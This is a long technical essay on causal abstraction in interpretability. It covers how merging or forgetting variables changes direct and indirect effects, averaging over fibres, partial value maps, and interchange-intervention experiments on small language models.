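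Suppose a network chooses between "true" and "false", and the difference between their logits is

d = 3m + r − 2

where m and r are hidden units that both copy a single input x. The answer is "true" when d is positive. For the four combinations of m and r, d is −2, −1, 1 or 2, and it is positive exactly when m is 1. A high-level model in which x determines m and m alone determines the answer is therefore an exact constructive abstraction, with r forgotten.

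When x changes from 0 to 1, this high-level model has a total effect of 1, an indirect effect of 1 and a direct effect of 0. All three are correct for the answer. But d rises from −2 to 2, a total effect of 4, of which 3 passes through m and 1 through r. A quarter of the change in the logits therefore bypasses m, although m carries the whole effect in the high-level model.

An output map that multiplies the output by a constant or adds a constant to it preserves this information, because all three effects keep their proportions. A map that cuts the output off at a threshold doesn't preserve those proportions, so a researcher who validates a high-level model only on answers can't use that model to estimate what share of a logit difference passes through a component.

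*Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2024) proves a related result about arrows in causal graphs. If an abstraction is consistent under interventions, an arrow in the high-level model implies a causal connection in the low-level one, even when the value maps are many-to-one. The converse requires one-to-one value maps. The theorem concerns probabilistic models and makes some standard assumptions, but the reason it holds applies to networks too. If two translated outputs differ, the original outputs must differ, but different outputs may have the same translation.

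Claims that an effect exists are therefore safer than claims that none does. If changing the mediator changes the output in an exact high-level model, it also does so in the network. But the network may have an effect that is missing from the model because the model's output variable is too coarse to capture it.

### Direct effects through forgotten neurons

Forgetting variables never makes an effect wrong, but it can change which effects count as direct. Suppose two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, each copy an input x, and the output is y = h₁ + h₂. Changing x from 0 to 1 raises y by 2, and in the network this effect passes entirely through the hidden units.

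If an explanation keeps h₁ and omits h₂, its output mechanism becomes y = h₁ + x. This explanation is an exact abstraction of the network. It divides the total effect of x on y, which is 2, into an indirect effect of 1 through h₁ and a direct effect of 1, which in the network passes through h₂. The split depends entirely on which units the explanation includes.

| Units in the explanation | Total | Direct | Indirect |
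|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| h₁ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂, as one mediator | 2 | 0 | 2 |

All three rows are correct, because an effect is direct only relative to a list of mediators. The second row is misleading if someone reads it as evidence that the network has a connection that skips its hidden layer.

Under Schooltink and Zennaro's general rule for the graph, one cluster of variables gets an arrow to another if the low-level model has a directed path between them on which every intermediate variable has been dropped. In their example, smoking and air pollution both leave tar in the lungs, and the tar causes cancer and shortness of breath. If a researcher can't measure tar and drops it, smoking and pollution each get a direct arrow to both illnesses. If the researcher instead put tar into one of the other clusters, the model would lose either the ability to intervene on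 the two causes separately or the ability to predict the two illnesses separately.

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, make the same point about image classifiers. They trained a network to classify celebrities in photographs as young or not, and explained its outputs with concepts such as youth, grey hair and glasses. These concepts describe the person, so the mediators come before the network's input rather than inside the network. The effects still divide in the same way.

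Bjøru and colleagues consider three vocabularies. If youth is the only concept, its whole effect on the classifier is direct. If the vocabulary also includes grey hair and glasses, part of the effect passes through them. If it includes every physical feature through which age shows, the direct effect is zero. The total effect is the same in all three cases, and they conclude that it is a more consistent measure than the direct effect.

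This argument is about how the definitions work, and the researchers did not measure the effect under all three vocabularies. They ran a related comparison with the middle one, using an image generator to alter photographs. They calculated the probability that making a person old would change the classifier's output from young to old, first with grey hair and glasses free to change along with age, then with both held fixed, which leaves only the direct effect.

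For the photographs of young people that the classifier had called young, the probability of a changed verdict was 0.972 when the other concepts could change and 0.966 when they were fixed, so almost all of the effect was direct. For one woman's photograph, the probabilities were 0.121 and zero. When the generated image showed her as old but without grey hair or glasses, the classifier still called her young. In a second classifier, which judged attractiveness, adding make-up to young women without it changed an unfavourable verdict with probability 0.410 when the shape of the nose and eyebrows could also change, and 0.353 when it could not. These probabilities are not effect sizes, and they depend on the generator and on an assumed causal model of the concepts. Still, the direct share seems to vary a good deal between cases even when the vocabulary stays the same.

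### Total effects do not test the mediator

The total effect of an input on an output depends only on the function the network computes, so two networks that compute the same function have the same total effects even if their internals differ. A high-level model that predicts the outputs correctly therefore gets every input-to-output total effect right, even if it is wrong about the mediator.

The network with two cancelling units, o = h − u, is a more extreme case than the comparison model of the maximum network. Suppose a high-level model merges the two values of h and gives the input no effect on the output, either directly or through h. The total effect is correctly zero, but in the network, changing the input from 0 to 1 has an indirect effect of 1 through h and a direct effect of −1 through u.

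A sorting example in Geiger and colleagues shows how much an explanation can discard while keeping total effects. Bubble sort orders a list by repeatedly passing through it and swapping neighbours that are out of order. They write the algorithm as a causal model with infinitely many variables, so that it can handle lists of any length. They then remove the individual comparisons and swaps, group the successive values at each position in the list, and merge each of these histories into the value on which it settles. The final model maps an unsorted list to a sorted one. It correctly predicts that changing the input from (3, 1, 2) to (3, 1, 5) changes the result from (1, 2, 3) to (1, 3, 5). Nothing specific to bubble sort remains, so the model would make the same prediction for any other sorting algorithm.

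This is enough for some purposes. Geiger and colleagues discuss a benchmark on how the quality of a restaurant's food affects the star rating that a network predicts from a written review. A model with two variables, food quality and predicted rating, can represent this effect, regardless of whether any map of the network's activations is one-to-one.

The popular method LIME also works at the level of input-output behaviour. It fits a simple model to a network's behaviour on inputs close to a chosen one, and its designers see it as an advantage that this works for any kind of model. LIME gives the same explanation for two networks that behave identically but work differently inside. Geiger and colleagues object that such an explanation reveals nothing meaningful about the causal structure between input and output.

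In the cancelling network, changing the *hidden* variable h from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, but no experiment on the inputs alone would show this total effect.

### Mediation as a three-variable chain

Mediation analysis fits into this framework as an abstraction with three variables. Geiger and colleagues take a network's inputs as X, a hidden vector as Z and the outputs as Y, leave out all other variables and merge no values. If the resulting model is the chain X → Z → Y, then Z completely mediates the effect of the inputs, that is, the indirect effect equals the total effect. This is because the output in a chain depends only on Z, so giving Z the value it takes on an input x′ produces the same output as running the network on x′.

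The inference is reliable only from the chain to complete mediation, which is how the preprint by Geiger and colleagues states it. The journal version calls the two equivalent, which is too strong without further conditions.

Suppose h₁ and h₂ both copy an input x, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. When x changes from 0 to 1, the total effect is 1. Setting h₁ to 1 while x stays at 0 also raises the output to 1, so the indirect effect through h₁ equals the total effect and, by the definition, h₁ completely mediates the change. But if h₁ is held at 0 while x changes, there is still a direct effect of 1, because h₂ can produce the output by itself. The three-variable model therefore has an arrow from X to Y and is not a chain.

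The indirect effect of a change from x to x′ equals the total effect exactly when the output on input x, with the mediator set to its value on x′, is the same as the output on x′. This is also the condition for the reverse change, from x′ to x, to have no direct effect. In this network, the change from 1 to 0 has no direct effect, but the change from 0 to 1 has a large one. A researcher who wants to infer a chain must therefore check both directions for every pair of inputs.

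Even that does not establish the chain for mediator values that no input produces. Let h copy an input x that is 0 or 1, and let the output be

y = h + max(h + x − 2, 0)

When h is 0 or 1, the second term is zero and y equals h, so every interchange intervention shows complete mediation. If we set h to 2, the output is 2 when x is 0 and 3 when x is 1. The network has a direct connection from x to y that no swap between inputs can reveal.

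## The view that a high-level intervention is an average over low-level ones

When a value map merges values that have different effects, separating them would satisfy the abstract invariance condition, but the high-level model might then have too many values to understand, or include distinctions that nobody has measured. A researcher can instead keep the merged value and treat an intervention on it as a random choice among the low-level interventions it could refer to. The high-level model then predicts the average result.

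### Total cholesterol

The usual example is total cholesterol, the sum of a harmful kind (LDL) and a protective kind (HDL). Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call an intervention on such a variable ambiguous, because setting the total does not determine the values of the underlying causes. They invented the following figures.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
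|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 |

If a drug sets total cholesterol to medium, the risk becomes 0.1 or 0.8, depending on which kind of cholesterol the drug leaves high. The risk in the whole population is 0.48, so the same high-level intervention could lower the risk or raise it.

They consider four ways to report the effect. A researcher could give the whole range, answer "can't tell", assign a probability to each combination of HDL and LDL and take an average, or give one possible result without mentioning the others. They call the last option misleading. A randomized trial would produce this kind of answer, because its data would not show that another drug could reach the same total cholesterol and have the opposite effect.

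The average depends on how common each combination is. In the example population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other. About 73% of the people with a medium total therefore have the harmful combination, high LDL and low HDL, and the average risk for "medium" is 0.61.

Whether an intervention's effect is ambiguous also depends on the outcome considered. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on the total, so setting the total to medium always gives a risk of 0.3. The risk of another disease depends only on HDL, and is 0.2 when HDL is low and 0.9 when it is high. Setting the total to medium therefore has a definite effect on heart disease but an ambiguous effect on the other disease.

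### Turning the lost detail into randomness

Xia and Bareinboim turned averaging into a general method in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (ICML 2025). Their main example has two insurance companies, z₁ and z₂, that sell the same three plans in different proportions.

| Plan | Price | Share of z₁'s sales | Share of z₂'s sales | Chance that a claim succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
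| x₁ | cheap | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| x₂ | cheap | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| x₃ | expensive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The company affects the outcome of a claim only through which plan the customer has. The high-level model includes the company and the outcome, but records the plan only as cheap or expensive. Setting the plan to "cheap" is therefore ambiguous, because claims succeed with probability 0.9 under the cheap plan x₁ and 0.1 under the cheap plan x₂.

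Xia and Bareinboim's solution is to forget only *part* of a variable, and they call the result a projected abstraction. They build it in four steps:

1. Split the plan into the part the high-level model keeps, which is the price category, and a remainder that says which plan within the category it is. The two parts together determine the plan.
2. Move the remainder into the high-level model's background randomness, where nobody observes it or intervenes on it.
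3. Give the remainder a probability distribution, based on how often each plan occurs.
4. Build the high-level mechanism for the outcome by recombining the two parts into a plan, applying the original mechanism and translating the result.

The third step determines what an intervention means. Suppose we set a high-level variable to v. For each low-level value c in the fibre of v, the probability of choosing c is

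P(c | τ_C(c) = v, pa)

Here τ_C is the value map, and pa stands for the values of the variable's direct causes in the high-level model. A further term accounts for hidden common causes. A hard intervention in the high-level model thus becomes a soft intervention in the low-level one, meaning one that draws the value from a distribution instead of fixing it.

The plan's direct cause is the company. Of the cheap plans that z₁ sells, 80% are x₁ and 20% are x₂, and for z₂ the shares are the other way round. Setting the plan to "cheap" therefore gives the following chances of success:

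- for z₁, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
- for z₂, 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

If the companies are equally large, x₁ and x₂ are equally common overall, and weighting by overall frequency gives 0.5. Xia and Bareinboim reject these weights because the weights do not depend on the company, even though a cheap plan from z₁ is usually a good one. The weights would also distort the effect of the company. A model that used them throughout would predict a success rate of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70 for both companies, when the true rates are 0.82 and 0.58.

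They also considered using the plan that each customer would have had without the intervention. "Set the plan to cheap" would then leave a customer with x₁ on x₁. But this rule doesn't determine which plan a customer with x₃ should get, and it requires information about individuals that is rarely available after an intervention.

### What the construction guarantees

Xia and Bareinboim prove that the high-level model agrees with the low-level one on three kinds of query, even when merged values have different effects. Observational queries are about what happens when nobody intervenes, such as how often claims succeed on the cheap plans that z₁ sells. Interventional queries are about what would happen under an intervention, such as giving everyone at z₁ a cheap plan. Counterfactual queries are about the same individual under different conditions, such as whether a claim that failed under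 an expensive plan would have succeeded under a cheap one.

Part of this guarantee holds by definition, because the low-level counterpart of "set the plan to cheap" is defined as the weighted mixture of x₁ and x₂, so the two models agree about the mixture. The theorem adds that one ordinary causal model can reproduce all the mixtures, including those in counterfactual queries that compare several interventions. The theorem doesn't imply that any particular plan behaves like the average.

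If the companies are equally large, the high-level model predicts that moving everyone from a cheap plan to an expensive one raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.9, an effect of 0.4. But no switch from one specific plan to another has that effect. Switching from x₁ to x₃ has no effect, and switching from x₂ to x₃ has an effect of 0.8.

### A preserved total effect with the mediation reversed

The company's total effect does carry over, because an intervention on the company is unambiguous and the weights reproduce each company's own mix of plans. Xia and Bareinboim do not divide this effect into direct and indirect parts, but one can do so from their figures.

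When customers move from z₂ to z₁, their success rate rises from 0.58 to 0.82, a total effect of 0.24. In the detailed model, if customers move to z₁ but keep the plans they would have had at z₂, the rate stays at 0.58 because only the plan affects success, so the direct effect is zero. If they stay at z₂ but get the plans they would have had at z₁, the rate rises to 0.82, so the indirect effect is 0.24.

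In the merged model, the mediator is the price category. Both companies sell cheap plans to half their customers, so changing the company doesn't change the distribution of the mediator. If we hold the category as it was at z₂ and change the company to z₁, the success rate is 0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.82. If we instead keep the company at z₂ and give the category the distribution it has at z₁, the rate is 0.5 × 0.26 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.58.

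| Model | Total | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact plan as mediator | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Price category as mediator | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |

So a lossy value map can preserve a total effect exactly and still reverse the conclusion about mediation. The reason is that the company affects the mix of plans *within* the cheap category. Write s(k, z) for the share of company z's customers in price category k, and m(k, z) for the average success rate among them. The merged model calculates

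direct effect = Σₖ s(k, z₂) × [m(k, z₁) − m(k, z₂)]

indirect effect = Σₖ [s(k, z₁) − s(k, z₂)] × m(k, z₂)

A change in the mix within a category alters m, so it counts as direct. Only a change in the shares of the categories counts as indirect.

The indirect effect can even have the wrong sign. Suppose z₁ sold x₁ to 60% of its customers, x₃ to the other 40%, and never sold x₂. Every claim at z₁ would then succeed with probability 0.9, and the total effect of moving from z₂ would be 0.32, all of it through the plan. The merged model would give an indirect effect of −0.064. In that model, z₁'s larger share of cheap plans would lower the chance of success, because the success rate for cheap plans would come from z₂'s mix, which is mostly x₂.

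A defender of the merged model could correctly reply that its answer is right for the mediator it uses, since with the original figures none of the difference between the companies comes from selling more plans in one price category than in the other. The model is misleading only if someone takes "cheap or expensive" to stand for the whole plan. Interpretability researchers are likely to do that, because they usually identify a high-level variable with the group of units in its cell. If those units encoded the exact plan, they would carry the whole effect, while the high-level variable would carry none.

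Statisticians face a related problem when they measure mediators badly. *Effect estimation in the presence of a misclassified binary mediator* (2024) reviews research finding that when a study sorts people into the wrong one of two mediator groups, and the errors are unrelated to the other variables, the estimated direct effect is too large and the indirect effect too small. In a simulation with 10,000 cases, *The Sources of Statistical Bias Series* (2021) split a continuous mediator at its median into "low" and "high". The true direct effect was 1.0 and the total effect 17.0, but adjusting for the two-valued mediator gave an estimated direct effect of 15.6. These are estimation errors, whereas the reversal in the insurance example occurs even when every probability is known exactly.

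### The arrows that the lost detail adds

The causal graph of the merged model agrees with this calculation. In the detailed model, arrows run from company to plan and from plan to outcome, with no arrow from company to outcome, so a direct effect is impossible. Xia and Bareinboim show that this graph is wrong once x₁ and x₂ become one value. They give three rules for correcting it, which apply to any variable X whose merged values act differently:

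- If Z causes X and X causes Y, add an arrow from Z to Y, because Z affects the detail that X no longer records.
- If Z and X share a hidden cause and X causes Y, add a hidden common cause of Z and Y and another of X and Y, because the hidden cause affects the lost detail as well.
- If X causes both Z and Y, add a hidden common cause of Z and Y, because both respond to the same lost detail.

The rules apply repeatedly until they add nothing new. The resulting graph captures all the constraints on the high-level variables, and in general none of its arrows is superfluous. In the insurance example, the first rule adds an arrow from company to outcome, which is needed to account for the direct effect of 0.24. The arrow does not mean that the company influences claims other than through the plan.

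The graph is also useful when the low-level mechanisms are unknown. A causal effect is identifiable if the available data and the graph together determine it. Xia and Bareinboim prove that a query about merged variables is identifiable across the two levels exactly when standard methods can identify it from the corrected graph and the translated data. A researcher can therefore apply those methods to the high-level variables alone.

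For the effect of a cheap plan, the technique is to calculate the success rate on cheap plans separately for each company and then average over companies. With equally large companies, this gives 0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.5. (The calculation printed in the paper gives 0.596, because it switches to a population in which z₁ has 70% of the customers.)

The extra arrows can make a query unidentifiable after merging even if it was identifiable before. The second rule adds a hidden common cause of X and its effect Y, which is the standard obstacle to learning causes from observation. Xia and Bareinboim suggest that a researcher who can't accept losing identifiability should choose a value map that satisfies the abstract invariance condition.

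### Experiments with images

Their first experiment tested whether the extra arrow matters to a model that learns from data. An image's colour depends on a digit from 0 to 9. Odd digits are red 90% of the time, and even digits are blue 90% of the time. The image's shade depends on its colour, with blue images light 70% of the time and red ones 30%. A label names the colour and is wrong 10% of the time. The high-level model records only whether the image is light or dark, so it discards colour, the one property that affects the label.

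The query was how often the label would be "red" if someone intervened to set the image of a 0 to be light. Under these probabilities, the correct answer is about 0.14. A graph with no arrow from digit to label must give the same answer, 0.34, for every digit.

Xia and Bareinboim trained three causal models made of neural networks and compared them over ten trials. With more data, error fell for both the model that used the full images and a merged model with the corrected graph. The merged model had lower error than the full-image model, which had to handle many more dimensions. A merged model with the uncorrected graph could not learn the answer.

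In the second experiment, models generated images of digits from a short code. Each digit was strongly associated with a colour, with zeros usually red and fives usually cyan. The models had to produce zeros as they normally occur (mostly red), zeros after an intervention on the digit (all colours), and the zeros that would have resulted from changing the digit in images of fives (mostly cyan). An earlier method by the same researchers did this with a code of 16 numbers, but failed when the code was a single bit. The new method, which samples the missing detail from the weights, produced good images of all three kinds even with one bit.

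This success is weaker evidence for the high-level variable than it may seem. If an image contains 100 bits of information and the code only 10, the sampler draws the other 90 at random. The resulting image is realistic and has the right code, but it may look quite different from the original. When the researchers took their codes from an untrained network with random weights, image quality stayed the same for codes of 1 to 256 binary digits, so good images don't show that a code represents anything useful.

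### Objections to the average

Critics can object that the average depends on weights that the high-level description does not supply. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) makes this point about treatments that are sums of several components. An intervention on the sum needs an explicit distribution over the components. It is also ambiguous whether the intervention cuts the components off from their usual causes or constrains only their total. Under the weights that Xia and Bareinboim chose, the company still influences the exact plan after someone has set the price category, and this remaining influence produces the direct effect.

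There seems to be no neutral way to choose the weights. In 2017, Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causal inference, studied interventions of the form "set X to a or b". *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) reports his conclusion that any precise probabilities for these interventions must rest on ad hoc, metaphysical assumptions.

The weights can determine the sign of an effect. Let A be the sum of two components, where each unit of the first adds 1 to the outcome and each unit of the second adds 10. Suppose that A = 1 usually arises from one unit of the second component and A = 2 from two units of the first. Raising A from 1 to 2 then lowers the average outcome from about 10 to about 2, although both components raise it. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025) shows that estimates from real studies can go wrong in a similar way, giving the aggregate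 a negative effect when every component has a positive one. One of its examples of an aggregate is education, where the same recorded value can cover very different institutions, curricula and teaching methods.

*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) argues that such cases are common, and that for many everyday variables even weak rules about merged values acting alike will fail. In its toy example, X₁ causes Y₁ and Y₂ causes X₂, and the high-level variables are the average of the two X's and the average of the two Y's. Changing the X average through X₁ changes the Y average, but changing it through X₂ does not. Changing the Y average through Y₂ changes the X average. So the direction of causation between the averages depends on how someone intervenes. Projected abstractions don't cover this case, because they require the cells to have a causal order.

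Another objection is that weights from one set of inputs may be wrong for another. In the maximum network with base input (1, 2), we can set the comparison variable to "yes" by copying the gap from a random source input whose first number is at least as large as its second. If the source numbers are whole numbers from 1 to 6, with all pairs equally likely, the average output is 2.33. If they run only from 1 to 3, the same network's average output is 1.83.

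Medical researchers face this difficulty when a treatment comes in several versions. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed, which may be followed by different durations and methods of feeding. A programme that persuades more mothers to start may change the mix of durations and methods, so an effect estimated among mothers who chose to start may not apply to those it persuades.

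The average also may not match the output of any single run. In the example with numbers from 1 to 6, the possible outputs are 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4, so an average of 2.33 can be correct for the whole set of edits even though no single edit produces it. The average is therefore little help in predicting what one edit will do to one output.

The best reply is that the average is well defined once a researcher states the weights. *Mediation effects that emulate a target randomised trial* (2019) does this for mediators such as mental health, which many programmes might improve with different results. It replaces "improve mental health" with a random draw from a stated distribution, chosen to reflect what a realistic programme might achieve. It still ranks the resulting evidence below evidence about well-defined interventions. In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015), Chalupka, Eberhardt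 and Perona avoid the need for weights by merging only states that have the same effect.

Stating the weights gives the average a definite meaning, but doesn't make it apply to new inputs or individual runs. It also doesn't prevent the reversal of mediation, which occurred even though the weights were stated and exactly right.

### Sampling a fibre in a network

Researchers can estimate such averages for a neural network without a causal graph, because they can set its units directly. They choose a high-level value, collect source inputs on which the cell has that value, patch the cell's activations from each source into the base run, and average the outputs. Xia and Bareinboim mention mechanistic interpretability as a promising application, but their experiments don't include it.

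Their rule for choosing weights needs adjusting here because a network is deterministic. If the high-level model records the full input, the cell has only one value for each input. When an input gives the customer an expensive plan, a cheap plan never occurs with that input, so the rule provides no weights for setting the plan to "cheap". The researcher has to select sources by a coarser description of the input, such as the company.

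The direct and indirect effects depend on how the source runs are chosen. Suppose a network has a hidden cell that encodes the exact plan, and outputs the chance that a claim succeeds, with the same figures as before. If sources always come from the same company as the edited run, the direct effect of moving from z₂ to z₁ is 0.24 and the indirect effect is zero, as in the merged model. If sources come from both companies equally, setting the plan to "cheap" gives 0.5 on average and setting it to "expensive" gives 0.9, regardless of the company in the base input. Every edited set of runs then averages 0.70. Compared with the unedited rate of 0.58 for z₂, this gives a direct effect of 0.12 and an indirect effect of 0.12. Copying the exact plan from a matching source run gives a direct effect of zero and an indirect effect of 0.24. The total effect is 0.24 under all three procedures.

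Sampling from both companies also provides a simple check of whether the members of a fibre act alike. If we replace each plan in the runs for z₂ with a random plan of the *same* price category, nothing changes in the high-level model, but the average output rises from 0.58 to 0.70. This is direct evidence that the members act differently. An unchanged average would be weaker evidence that they act alike, because increases and decreases can cancel out, so the researcher should also compare the individual outputs. For cheap plans, these would be a mixture of 0.9 and 0.1, which an average of 0.5 hides.

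## The view that an explanation need only cover activations and inputs it was built for

The averaging approach keeps every member of a fibre and gives each one a weight. Researchers can also make the fibres smaller by assigning high-level values only to activations that some input produces. The explanation then does not cover any other activations.

Beckers and Halpern require total maps, which assign a high-level state to every low-level state, but they let researchers exclude interventions. In one of their examples, the low-level model describes an object by its velocity, height and mass, and the high-level model describes it by its kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass changes both energies but doesn't determine the value of either, so no high-level intervention matches it, and they exclude that intervention. The map still assigns both energies to every combination of velocity,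 height and mass.

### Why a total map can ask too much

In the "and" network, for example, the two value maps send a feature value of 1 to true and 0 to false, and the high-level model is exact for every intervention that uses those values. Suppose we extend both maps to all real numbers and still count the answer as true when o is positive.

Setting the features (y₁, y₂) to (1.5, 0) gives an o of about 0.1, so the network answers true. The high-level model answers true only when V₁ and V₂ are both true, so 0 would have to mean true for V₂. Setting the features to (0, 4) gives an o of about 0.6, so 0 would have to mean true for V₁ as well. The high-level model would then answer true for (0, 0), but the network answers false. The extension therefore fails whatever threshold we choose between true and false.

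A supporter of total maps can reply that this verdict is right, because the network adds two numbers and compares the sum with a threshold, which is not the same as computing "and". The two sides disagree about whether an explanation must describe what a network would do in states it never enters on its own.

### Building the map from observed activations

Geiger and colleagues build a partial map by pairing the values that the two models take on the same inputs, so they need to start with only the cells and the value maps for the inputs. In their hand-wired equality network, each input consists of four shapes, each drawn from three possible shapes and encoded as a pair of numbers. Pairs that don't encode one of the three shapes have no reading. There are 81 possible inputs, so at most 81 points in the four-dimensional space of each hidden cell have readings. The output map, however, covers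 all real numbers, because it depends only on which of two scores is larger.

This recipe assigns readings by stipulation, so the evidence for the explanation comes from interventions, not from the pairing itself. Their equality example has 6,561 combinations of base and source inputs for swapping one intermediate variable, and 531,441 for swapping both from separate sources. Their code confirms that the network and the high-level model agree on all of them.

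### Two inputs with the same activation

Geiger and colleagues point out that the recipe fails if two inputs produce the same activation but require different high-level values. Suppose a network computes "or" with one hidden unit, h = x₁ + x₂, and answers true when h is at least 1. The proposed high-level model copies the first input into a variable V and answers "V or the second input".

| x₁, x₂ | h | V | Answer in both models |
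|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | false | false |
| 0, 1 | 1 | false | true |
| 1, 0 | 1 | true | true |
| 1, 1 | 2 | true | true |

The two models agree on every input, but V has no value map because h = 1 would have to map to both false and true.

When (0, 0) is the base of a swap, the sources (0, 1) and (1, 0) both set h to 1, so they make the same edit and the network outputs true both times. The high-level model predicts false for the first source and true for the second, so one prediction must be wrong. A researcher who ran all sixteen swaps without trying to build the map would measure an interchange intervention accuracy of 75% and might conclude that the explanation is mostly right. If the two readings led to the same answer on every base input, the score would not reveal the conflict.

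Changing the variable resolves the conflict here. If V means "at least one input is 1", then 0 maps to false, and 1 and 2 map to true. No conflict can arise if different inputs always produce different activations, an assumption used in some theoretical results.

### Edits that lead to a state with no reading

An edit can set cells only to activations that have readings and still push a later cell into a state that has none. Suppose a network has an input x that is 0 or 1, a cell a that copies x, and a cell b that equals 3a + x. The network's answer is true when b is above 2. In the high-level model, A copies the input, B copies A, and B is the answer.

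On ordinary inputs, b is 0 or 4, so only these values of b have a reading. If we copy a = 1 into the run on x = 0, b becomes 3 and the answer is true. If we copy a = 0 into the run on x = 1, b becomes 1 and the answer is false. The high-level model predicts both answers correctly. But the values 3 and 1 have no reading, so the resulting states have no complete translation.

Geiger and colleagues count the exact transformation equation as false in such cases, so this high-level model is not an exact abstraction even though all its answers are right. They mention two alternatives. The first requires every solution of the network to translate to a solution of the high-level model. A feed-forward network has only one solution, so the result is the same. The second maps undefined states to an extra value, and the equation then holds only if the high-level model also produces that value.

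A researcher who compares only the answers would instead report perfect agreement. That is enough to show that a affects the answer, but not that it does so by making B true. Counting every b above 2 as true would make the abstraction exact here, but the inputs don't establish that reading.

The strict convention also causes a problem in the definition of ω. Geiger and colleagues translate an intervention by translating every network state compatible with it. Fixing the input leaves the hidden units free to take any value, so many compatible states have no defined translation, and the strict convention would exclude even ordinary inputs. Their equality example works only if we skip those states when translating interventions.

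### Which effects carry over

A partial map can support claims about total, direct and indirect effects, because measuring them requires only mediator values that inputs produce. If the high-level model is exact for the interchange interventions involved, the earlier proof applies and all three effects computed from it are correct.

The explanation does not predict the effects of other edits. Ablation means disabling part of a network, and a common form replaces an activation with its average over many inputs. In the "and" network, the average of y₁ over the four inputs is 0.5. Setting y₁ to 0.5 on the input (1, 1) lowers o from 0.08 to −0.56 and changes the answer to false. But 0.5 means neither true nor false, so this result neither supports nor refutes the claim that y₁ stands for V₁. Zero does have a meaning here, because inputs with x₁ = 0 set y₁ to zero. Zeroing an activation can therefore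 test an explanation in some networks but not in others.

Geiger and colleagues interpret ablations using a different high-level model, which has an input, an output and a switch for whether the component is ablated. This model can show that a concept matters to the network's behaviour, but not how the network uses the concept's values, because it has no variable for them.

Steering raises a similar problem, because adding a fixed vector to a language model's activations may move them to values that no input produces. For example, let a hidden unit c be 0 on every input, and let the output be x + 5c. Setting c to 1 raises the output by 5, but swapping its value between inputs has no effect. The unit can therefore be used to control the output, though it plays no part in how the network normally computes it. Geiger and colleagues say that a successful analysis with interchange interventions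 implies an ability to control the network, but that the reverse does not hold. They allow ω to cover steering edits instead of swaps, but the analysis then no longer shows how the network computes its answers.

The restriction is reasonable for explaining ordinary behaviour, but it is a serious limitation when using the explanation to predict the effects of steering, or of editing a sparse autoencoder's features in ways that take the network outside its usual states.

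### Different explanations for different inputs

An explanation can also cover only some inputs. Pîslar and colleagues point out that an accuracy of 70% is hard to interpret, because the explanation could be mostly right or completely misleading. They divide the inputs into groups and give each group its own high-level model. The combined model contains the intermediate variables of all these models, and any variable that does not apply to the current input takes a null value.

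In their example of adding three numbers, x, y and z, the combined model first computes x + y when x is at most 3, and y + z when x is from 4 to 6. For larger x, it adds all three numbers at once. On (2, 5, 4), the variable for x + y is 7 and the variable for y + z is null. On (5, 5, 4), the first is null and the second is 9.

They measure an explanation's strength by the share of inputs it assigns to a model with real internal structure, rather than to a trivial model that computes the whole answer in one step. To group the inputs, they test swaps between all pairs of inputs. For each candidate model, they start with the inputs that have the most successful swaps and add more as long as the group's average accuracy stays above a threshold. They assign the largest group to its model, remove those inputs and repeat.

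They tried this on GPT-2 small, trained separately on two tasks. The first task was to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs, and they examined layer 7. Combined models covered more inputs than single ones at thresholds of 90% and above. The second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs, and they examined layer 10. At a threshold of 100%, single models covered at most half the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. At 80%, each single model covered all the inputs, so combining them did not increase coverage.

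Some of this improvement is expected, because the researchers chose the groups using the same swaps they then scored. The groups also limit what we can claim about mediation. Changing the input from (2, 5, 4) to (5, 5, 4) has a total effect of 3, which the combined model predicts correctly. But finding the indirect effect through x + y would require copying that variable's null value into the first run and adding 4 to it, and that sum is undefined. Such indirect effects make sense only when both inputs belong to the same group.

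### Sorting inputs by whether their activations can be swapped

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, use a similar method to find out why an explanation fails. They keep only inputs the network answers correctly and draw a graph with a point for each input and a line between two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions. They look for large groups, or buckets, in which at least 98% of the possible lines are present. Finding the largest fully connected group is computationally hard, so they grow groups from the ten best-connected inputs and keep the largest. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

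For their first task, they trained GPT-2 small to compute "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃", where each o is a comparison between two symbols in the input. They matched the final answer to a direction in layer 7 with about 78% accuracy. In one bucket, "o₁ and o₂" was always false, so the answer was o₃, while in the other it was always true. They inferred that the direction held o₃ and that the explanation needed a separate variable for "o₁ and o₂". They then repeated the procedure on that variable, which separated out o₁, and recovered the whole formula.

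The second task tested how Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model from Google, retrieves a name from a list. Each prompt had ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and a question such as "Who filled a cup?". The hypothesis was that the network finds the name by the position of the relevant sentence. Only 24% of input pairs allowed successful swaps in both directions at layer 15. The explanation worked mainly for the first three positions and the last, and failed in the middle. A rule based on position alone picked out new inputs with 90% interchange intervention accuracy, and a classifier using sparse autoencoder features reached 98%.

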